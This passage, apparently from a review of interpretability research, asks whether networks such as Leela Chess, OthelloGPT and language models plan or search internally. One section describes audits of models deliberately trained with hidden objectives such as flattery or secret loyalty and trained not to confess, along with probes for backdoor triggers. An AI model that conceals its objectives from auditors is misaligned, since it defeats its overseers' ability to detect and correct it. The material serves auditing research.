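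For the last step, the tester can erase what the probe reads. If a linear probe reads the exit's position along a direction *w*, the tester replaces *h* with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The probe's reading drops from 3 to 0, and the second number stays at 4. If the agent can no longer find the exit, it probably used the erased information, although erasure can also damage other information. If the agent still finds the exit, it may have another copy of the erased information elsewhere.

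### Why decodable does not mean used

Activations can contain information left over from earlier computation. They can also be used to predict a model's future outputs without containing a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning.

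Hanna and Ameisen also retested an earlier claim that language models plan their answers. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on one model, Llama-3-8B, could predict from activations at the end of the prompt which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the output switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. Other positions in the prompt may also have influenced the choice, but the information the probe read was not enough to determine it.

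### A language model in grid worlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines probes with behavioural tests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time towards a goal in grids drawn as text. The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. The model could see the whole grid but made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls.

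The researchers rotated the grids, reflected them, exchanged rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes kept the shortest route the same length, and none of them significantly affected performance. This is evidence against rules tied to a fixed direction, such as "go up and right", but a rule such as "step towards the goal and go round walls" would also be unaffected by these changes.

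When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A system that scored routes only by length would not make such detours, but an optimizer that also valued keys might.

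To test whether the model represented the grid, the researchers recorded its activations just before and just after it reasoned in writing. They trained a probe to identify what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. A nonlinear probe did best on 11-by-11 grids before the model reasoned, identifying 75.7% of squares correctly. A linear probe identified only 39.1% on the same grids. The decoded maps were blurred, with several squares near the true goal marked as the goal. But the probe's best guess at the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

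The gap between the two probes makes the result harder to interpret. The model may store its map in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the nonlinear probe may compute the map itself from traces of the text. A tester could investigate by training the nonlinear probe on activations from an untrained copy of the model and on the text alone.

The researchers next checked whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% were, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

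Luck probably explains part of that figure. On an open floor, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so even a randomly wrong map would make many bad moves look optimal. Across all the model's moves, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, whereas a map that the model actually followed should have fitted better than the real grid. The researchers suggest that reducing the blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal lost information. Allowing several positions made the decoded maps fit better than the real grid, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

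They also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted all ten at once, because a decoder that could see its own earlier predictions might guess the later moves from them. After the model had reasoned, the best decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before reasoning. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning, when the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases.

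Random guessing, which would predict all five moves correctly only 0.1% of the time, is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. A program that always guessed five moves to the right might do much better. Larger decoders were not consistently more accurate, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the grids by itself.

Finally, the researchers moved the agent or the goal in 7-by-7 grids so that the best move changed, and patched activations between the two versions. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did, but only when the patch was applied to the text of the grid or to the token just before the answer. These results are weak evidence about whether the model uses the decoded map. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is much like showing the model a different grid, and replacing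 them just before the answer may simply copy the answer. Single-layer patches could fail even if the model uses the map, because it may hold the information in many layers.

Even if the model used its map, this would be weak evidence of search, because a rule of thumb can use one too, as in the taxi network. If 95% of optimizers and 85% of heuristic systems have a decodable map, finding a map raises the probability that a system is an optimizer from 50% to only 53%.

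### Editing the goal of a maze network

Single edits worked much better in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, which controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a version trained with the cheese always in the top right 5-by-5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

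The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance should not matter to a system that compares routes only by their length, so this preference looks more like a heuristic that responds to nearby cheese.

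About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active near the cheese and replaced their activations with ones from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

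The researchers could then redirect the mouse by setting one of these 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the place that corresponded to the edited activation. But it was harder to steer to places far from the path to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

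These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents a goal and uses it, but they don't test how it finds a route. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to any square and no need to compare routes. A network could fill in the dead ends and follow the remaining path to whichever square its cheese channels marked. Editing a channel would redirect that network just as well as one that searched for a route. Mazes with several routes to the edited position, each of a different length, would be a better test.

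### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming poems are a useful test of planning in language models, because a writer who thinks of the rhyme only at the end of a line may find that no rhyming word fits. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it chose the last word, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are units that each respond to a recognizable concept.

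Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The planned word also changed the words that led up to it, so the model used look-ahead. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

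The model's choice of rhyme is closer to search than following a single stored route would be, because two candidate words were active at once. However, the experiments do not show that the model worked out how a line ending in each word would go and compared the results. Each word might simply have been activated by its links with the rhyme and the topic, and the model might have used the more strongly activated one.

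*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) later tested for the same behaviour in 23 models with downloadable weights. Maar and colleagues used steering vectors, which are patterns added to a network's activations. To make a vector that changes the rhyme from "pain" to "sick", they subtracted the average activations for lines that rhyme with "pain" from those for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding such vectors near the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the second. They conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan implicitly.

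A model that does not plan could also respond to this intervention. If it wrote most of the second line without regard to rhyme and looked back for the rhyme only at the end, changing the information stored at the last word of the first line would still change the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found roughly this mechanism in the larger Qwen-3 models they studied. Certain features activate when the second line is about to end and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound to match.

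To distinguish these mechanisms, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, took pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one line into the other at either the last word or the line break. Patching at the last word should change the rhyme under either mechanism, but patching at the line break should change it only if the model has already stored the rhyme there and uses that copy. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

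| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme word at the line break in the largest models of all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. The other models are one of the clearest examples of networks holding information they do not seem to use. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough. The difference between the models is much too large to be due to sampling chance, but it might not hold for other kinds of writing.

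A stored rhyme is more like a plan if it shapes the words before it. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the second line. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the rhyme had shaped the earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with a different comparison. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme and kept the words that the models wrote before the rhyming word. The models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after those words than after the words they had originally written.

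The same Qwen-3 models did plan over a shorter distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. But this requires only two linked rules, from financial records to "accountant" and from "accountant" to "an". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising within the same programming task. Evidence of planning on one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

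### Hidden objectives and value estimates

In these experiments the tester already knew what to look for, but an auditor who suspects that training has given a model an unwanted objective may have to discover what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asking teams of auditors to find it. One of their techniques is to make the model write the user's next message, which may reveal what the model conceals in its own replies.

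In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% when a second model helped it generate many text fragments for the target model to continue.

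Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents describing the hidden behaviour and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Part of the problem was how the investigator used the tools, because it sometimes had useful evidence but did not recognize it.

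Success in such an audit does not show that the model has an objective. A model might flatter users because it compares possible replies and picks the one most likely to please, or because it has learned to open every reply with praise. An auditor who guessed "flattery" would be right in both cases. Probes that detect hidden behaviour have the same limit. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that almost perfectly distinguished inputs that triggered a model's hidden bad behaviour from other inputs. Such a probe could give good warning of the behaviour, but it would respond the same way whether the model was pursuing an objective or following a rule that links the trigger to the behaviour.

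Other researchers have looked for value functions, which are closer to the scores a search needs. In the grid worlds, a square's value depends only on its distance from the goal. Probes could estimate this distance from GPT-OSS-20B's activations to within about three steps, but explained less than half of its variation. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe trained on rewards to find "value neurons" in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B. Setting the top 1% of these neurons to zero in certain layers made the model worse at mathematics. The study calls this evidence preliminary, partly because some of these neurons may coincide with unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the model more generally. A model might also use an estimate of its chances of success to decide when to check its work, rather than to choose between solutions.

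### Represented goals and scored candidates

An objective can guide behaviour directly, as in the rule "if the goal is the red exit, go left". In an internal optimizer, the objective has to affect behaviour by changing how candidate actions or plans score relative to each other. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to find the candidates and their scores as well as the objective.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left corridor leads to a red exit and the right corridor to a blue one. Its goal is the red exit, so it normally goes left. The tester has found activations that encode this goal, where each corridor leads, and what seems to be a score for each corridor.

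| Change to the activations | If the agent scores both corridors | If it follows "red goal, go left; blue goal, go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal to blue | The scores swap and it goes right | It goes right |
| Change the goal to blue but hold both scores fixed | It still goes left | It goes right |
| Keep the goal red but swap where the corridors lead | The scores swap and it goes right | It still goes left |

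The first change, which is the kind Mini and colleagues made when they edited the cheese channels, cannot distinguish the two agents. The second tests whether the goal acts through the scores. The third tests whether a supposed score is only an impulse to turn right, since a real score should depend on where the corridor leads.

The same approach could clarify how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" shows that "habit" can take its place, but it removes a candidate without changing how the candidates are judged. A tester could instead keep both words active and change the represented topic from hunger to routine. If the model compares the words by how well they suit the topic, "habit" should become stronger relative to "rabbit" and the model should choose it. If the tester then holds the strengths of both words fixed, changing the topic should no longer affect the choice.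 The tester would still have to show that those strengths reflect a prediction of how each line would turn out, not just a learned association between word and topic.

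## Tracing the computation: arithmetic, Othello and chess

Probes and edits can show which information a network uses, but they often don't show how it turns that information into an answer. To learn how, some researchers trace the computation. They find the components that matter for a task, work out what each one does, and test their account by removing or replacing components.

Researchers have mostly found large sets of simple rules in networks that do arithmetic or play Othello. They have found something closer to an algorithm, meaning a general procedure with definite steps, in small networks that find paths or predict sequences and in a strong chess network. Some algorithms don't involve search, such as solving a maze by filling in its dead ends, so a tester who finds an algorithm still has to check whether it compares candidates against an objective.

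### Arithmetic from crude rules

A language model could complete "226 − 68 =" by subtracting digit by digit, as children learn to do, or by recalling the answer from its training data. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the four models they studied did neither. They tested the models on short prompts with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. The models read each number as a single token.

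The researchers first located the circuit, a small set of components that can do the task without the rest of the network. To find and check it, they used only prompts that the models answered correctly. They replaced each component's activations, one component at a time, with those from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then raised the score of the correct answer in the second half of the network.

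To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of every component outside it with their averages over all arithmetic prompts. Let *N* be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. The circuit's faithfulness is then

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{none}}}{N_{\text{full}} - N_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *N*<sub>full</sub> comes from the intact model and *N*<sub>none</sub> from a model with every component averaged. The average faithfulness was 0.96, so by this measure the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

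The researchers then looked at individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. To see what a neuron responded to, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to only one of the two numbers.

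Rules this crude can still combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68, and one neuron raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, another of every answer ending in 8, and a third of every answer from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three increases, although no neuron has done the subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of rule types from the plots and wrote a program to match neurons to them. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covered. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. That figure alone is modest evidence, because a long enough list of rules will match many neurons by chance. Two ablation experiments provided a better test.

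In one experiment, the researchers deleted all the neurons of a single rule type. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. In the other experiment, they deleted neurons belonging to the rules that should apply to a particular prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than deleting the same number of neurons from rules that should not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, which has published copies from different stages of training, deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage tested, so the rules did not seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

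The model's mistakes also fit this account, in which imperfect rules vote on the answer. Prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less in total.

These results are strong evidence of a heuristic bundle, at least for short sums. However, the rule types include only patterns that people can recognize, and models that read numbers one digit at a time might use a different method. We can also infer little from these results about search in the same models. A subtraction has one answer, which a fixed procedure can calculate, so even a model that compares plans when it plays chess would not need to compare candidate answers.

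### Rules for the Othello board

The Othello network that represents the board internally was trained on sequences of random legal moves, only to predict which moves are legal next. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) traced how this network, which has eight layers and 25 million weights, computes the board state and the legal moves.

In Othello, a player flips a line of the opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of their own. A short program could apply this rule the same way from every square, but the network seems to have learned many local versions. One neuron implements the rule "if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's". It does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board, and it misfires when the pieces on B4 or C4 belong to the wrong player. Later layers then have to correct the error.

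The network finds legal moves partly by using neurons that detect particular arrangements of pieces. In three of the later layers, the researchers found neurons that detected 75.2% of the 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal, counting only neurons that each served a single move and had an F1 score above 0.99. The share rose to 90.6% when they also counted less specialized neurons and scores above 0.9.

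The ablation results are weaker than those for arithmetic. In layers 3 to 6, deleting the neurons that detected arrangements lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities for other squares. In the final layer, deleting them raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. The neurons clearly affect the right moves, but the study does not measure how much of the network's performance they explain, as the 96% figure does for arithmetic. The researchers' best guess is that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they do not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

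One reader of the study objected that a compact algorithm would look much the same if it ran in parallel. To find legal moves, a program loops over the squares and makes the same checks at each one. If every pass through the loop had its own neurons, an observer would see hundreds of separate local checks, even though a few lines of code could generate them all. The network also has little room to work in sequence, since it has only eight layers and updating the board one move at a time can take 60 steps.

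A researcher could test this objection by writing the short program, listing every local rule it implies, and looking for each rule in the network. If the network runs a parallel version of the program, it should contain nearly all of the rules in the same form. If it learned the rules separately, they should differ from place to place on the board and fail to cover some arrangements that were rare in training. The rule for A4 looks more like one learned separately, because it does not depend on who owns B4 and C4, but one rule is not enough to decide between the two explanations. Neither result would be evidence of search, since the network never has to choose a good move.

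### Climbing a tree from the goal

Finding a path is closer to planning. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to find paths in trees. Each puzzle was a list of a 16-node tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

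The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the connections are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 5→6, and the network has to get from 1 to 6. Each layer has one attention head, and the heads build the path as follows:

| Layer | What the attention head does | Path so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores each connection at its lower node, and copies the goal to the current position | 6 |
| 2 | Looks up the node above 6 | 5, 6 |
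| 3 | Looks up the node above 5 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 4 | Looks up the node above 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

The path now includes the current node, so the network can read off the next step, which is 2. Each of the last five layers can climb one level, so this method can reach a goal up to five connections away.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter version of patching. If the only job of layer 3 is to supply the node two levels above the goal, its output from a different tree should work equally well, provided the same node is two levels above the goal there too. The researchers made such replacements and calculated how much of the performance survived:

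$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *L* is an average prediction error. The share is 1 if the replacement does not increase the error and 0 if it leaves the network no better than random guessing. It was close to 1 for goals up to five connections away. This result shows that these heads matter because of the particular information the researchers identified, whereas ordinary patching could have shown only that they matter.

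When the goal is further away, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths on tokens no longer needed for anything else, such as commas, then joins them. Patching those tokens had no effect when the goal was up to four connections away and a large effect when it was more than five away. Although the network is small and was trained on one well-defined task, it learned a heuristic as well as this algorithm. As a fallback, it favours nodes directly below the current one unless they are dead ends.

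As in the mazes without loops, there is only one route to the goal, so tracing it back from the goal is not search in the sense of comparing candidates. The researchers also limited their detailed analysis to lists that ran from the bottom of the tree to the top.

### A learned version of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences in which a hidden rule turns each observation into the next. The rule differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the observations so far while its weights stay fixed. In a workshop abstract, they describe mesa-optimization as a learned process in which the network constructs an internal objective and then solves it through optimization.

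In the simplest version of the task, the hidden rule multiplies each observation *s* by a fixed matrix. If Φ is the network's current guess at that matrix, the proposed internal objective is the squared error of the guess on the observations so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent on this error changes the guess as follows:

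$$\Phi \leftarrow \Phi + \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} (s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'})\,s_{t'}^{\top}$$

Here *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose the observations are the single numbers 1, 2 and 4, so that the hidden rule is "double it" and the next number is 8. With a first guess of 0 and *η* = 0.1, the guess improves as follows:

| Steps taken | Guess at the multiplier | Predicted next number |
|---|---|---|
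| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 7 |

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can carry out one such step. When they trained networks with a single such layer, the weights were almost exactly those the proof describes. Standard transformers with three and seven layers made almost the same errors as three and seven steps, respectively, of a more elaborate version of the algorithm. This match is good evidence because the researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

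The researchers also considered a rival explanation, that the network finds the most similar earlier observation and predicts whatever followed it. That method needs attention to pick out one observation sharply, which linear attention cannot do. When each observation consisted of many numbers, replacing any attention layer after the first with a linear one barely changed performance.

It is less clear that the networks are optimizers by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective. If the first guess is 0, the prediction after one step is

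$$\eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'} \cdot s_t)$$

This formula adds up what followed each earlier observation, giving more weight to observations that resemble the current one. A network can calculate it without computing the error of any guess or comparing two guesses. The computation is both one step of gradient descent and a simple rule for predicting from similar cases. With more layers, the predictions approach those of the best-fitting matrix, and it becomes more useful to describe the computation as optimization. Even then, the squared error need not appear in the activations.

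If these networks are mesa-optimizers, their objective is to fit the current sequence, so it changes with every new sequence and is not the kind of lasting goal that deceptive alignment requires. The evidence also comes entirely from artificial sequences. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) suggested that similar mechanisms explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt, but *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) disputes this for real language models. Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use even on simple artificial tasks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers approach the answer faster than ordinary gradient descent would.

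### Looking for future moves in Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines it with tree search. They examined the network alone. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and its developers trained it to win games rather than for research.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token. It scores a move using the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that it might also store future moves in the activations for their squares. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the starting position. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

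Many chess puzzles yield to simple rules, so Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, to find harder ones. They began with 900,000 puzzles and applied three filters:

1. Discard the puzzle if the weak network gives any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%.
2. Discard it if Leela gives any of those moves a probability below 50%.
3. Discard it if the weak network gives the opponent's best reply a probability below 50%, so that the remaining lines of play are nearly forced.

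For each of the roughly 22,500 remaining puzzles, the researchers also needed a slightly different position from which to patch activations. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's output for that move. A simple rule might detect a new pawn attacking g6, for example, but the weak network would probably detect it too. From the remaining candidates, they picked the one that changed the weak network's overall output least.

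This procedure is a good way to test whether heuristics could explain the network's performance, and researchers could use it wherever they have a weaker network for the same task. But the weak network represents only shallow rules. Leela has about 280 times as many weights and might solve the remaining puzzles with a much larger set of rules.

The researchers measured each intervention's effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. If *p* starts at 50%, a fall of 1.5 lowers it to 18% and a fall of 1.88 lowers it to 13%. In the table, the "third move" is the player's second move, after the opponent's reply.

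| Intervention | Fall in log odds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the square where the third move lands, in layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most affected of the 61 other squares |
| Delete the link that carries information from that square to the square where the first move lands | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Much less from deleting the same head's 4,095 other links together |
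| Stop information leaving the third move's square through heads that follow the moves of that piece | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect with heads for other pieces, or on a random square |

The 61 other squares exclude the landing squares of the first and third moves and the square the researchers changed. In the early layers, patching the changed square had the greatest effect. The third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square had the greatest effect near the end. One would expect this order if the network works out a later move and then uses it to choose the first.

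The link in the second row is one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. It belongs to attention head L12H12, which seems to carry information from a future move back to the present one. The third row concerns 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, the researchers would block the rook heads from passing on what a rook could do from h4, such as giving checkmate.

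A stored pattern could explain some of this. The rule "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4 and the king is trapped" also depends on h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. But such a rule does not readily explain why one link matters across so many different puzzles, or why the effect depends on heads for the right piece. The probe that read the third move with 92% accuracy is further evidence of look-ahead. If 80% of networks that look ahead and 10% of those that only recognize patterns would produce all these results, a prior probability of 50% that Leela looks ahead would rise to 89%.

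That conclusion applies only to positions like the ones tested. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, but in only 47% of the original ones. When the squares differed, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the single link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other links combined. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specialized for sacrifices.

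The evidence for search is also much weaker than the evidence for look-ahead, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play. If 80% of networks that search and 60% of networks that calculate a single line would pass these tests, passing them would raise the probability of search from 50% to only 57%.

### Seven moves ahead, and two lines at once

Cruz extended the tests to longer lines, counting the moves of both players. Probes could predict the fifth move from Leela's activations. They also predicted the seventh somewhat better than probes on a random network did, but with low accuracy. Patching the fifth move's square also affected the first move in most types of puzzle.

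The effect was strong when the opponent had captured each of the player's earlier pieces on the square where it landed, but it almost disappeared when the player's fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. L12H12 responded to similar patterns whether they occurred at the start of the line or two moves later. It mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and another head was more important in other positions.

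L12H12 seems to use the same machinery at different depths, as a general procedure would. But the dependence on whether two moves share a square looks more like a collection of specialized rules, because a procedure that simply followed the rules of chess should not depend on this so much. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

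Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave about equal probability. The two moves had follow-ups on different squares. Patching the square of B's follow-up often made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa. The network therefore uses information about how both lines continue, which the earlier result had not shown.

This still doesn't show that Leela compares the outcomes of the two lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's probability automatically favours A. L12H12 seemed to process the two lines without passing information between them. Leela might boost each first move whenever a familiar follow-up is available, without estimating the result. If the boosts do reflect predicted results, however, picking the move with the highest score would be a simple form of search. A tester could try to change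 the represented outcome of line B from a win to a loss, while leaving its moves in place, and see whether Leela switches to A.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

All these experiments used puzzles that Leela solved or moves that were serious candidates, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined puzzles that Leela got wrong. The researchers cancelled the contributions of all layers after a certain point and used the network's output stage to select a move from what remained. Repeating this at every layer showed which move the network favoured at each stage of the computation.

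In a tournament between these truncated versions, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to about 1,000 in the middle layers and 2,268 for the full network. But for some puzzles, which the researchers call "forgotten", an intermediate layer favoured the winning move and the full network played something else. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela could find the rest of the winning line once it was given the first move.

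Many of the errors seem strange for a network that can look ahead. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the player. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who is winning. In 97.0% of cases, this output gave a higher score to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela chose.

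The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions and the middle layers had found the right move by luck or by a simple rule. Look-ahead was clearly present. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and in 61.6% of puzzles, deleting the single link in L12H12 had a larger effect than deleting all the head's other links together. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

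The last layers were overriding the correct move. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, that move still ranked first just before the final feed-forward layer. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead of the correct one. The researchers used scoring terms from an older chess program to measure what each layer favoured, such as threatening the opponent or protecting the king. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, and later layers gave more weight to safety.

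To test whether this caution caused the errors, the researchers added a pattern to the activations in the second-to-last layer that made Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats. They derived the pattern from ordinary games, not from the puzzles. Leela then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the change fixed 519 failures and introduced 129 new ones. Random patterns helped much less.

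The 71.7% is strong evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but some of the gain may not come from restoring the result of look-ahead. On the separate set, the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which no layer had found the solution. Solutions to chess puzzles often involve sacrifices, so making a network more aggressive could produce the right move even if it had not calculated what followed.

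The training objective does not explain the errors. Leela's network learns to match the moves that the full program chooses using tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned from the right answer. The researchers suggest that the preference for safety works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it leads to the wrong move.

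### Which mechanism decides

Leela therefore seems to contain both look-ahead and heuristics that can overrule it, even when the look-ahead has found a winning move. The last layer discards some winning moves, but it makes Leela much stronger overall. Without that layer, the network's rating was only 1,670, about 600 points lower. The path-finding network also combines an algorithm with a heuristic, but it uses the heuristic mainly when the goal is too far away for the algorithm.

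Finding an algorithm inside a network is thus not enough to predict what the network will do. A tester who knew only that Leela can look ahead would wrongly expect it to play a simple checkmate in two moves. Someone might also see the mistake and wrongly conclude that Leela cannot look ahead at all. This second error could matter for safety, because a small change to the network or its inputs might bring out an ability that the network does not ordinarily show.

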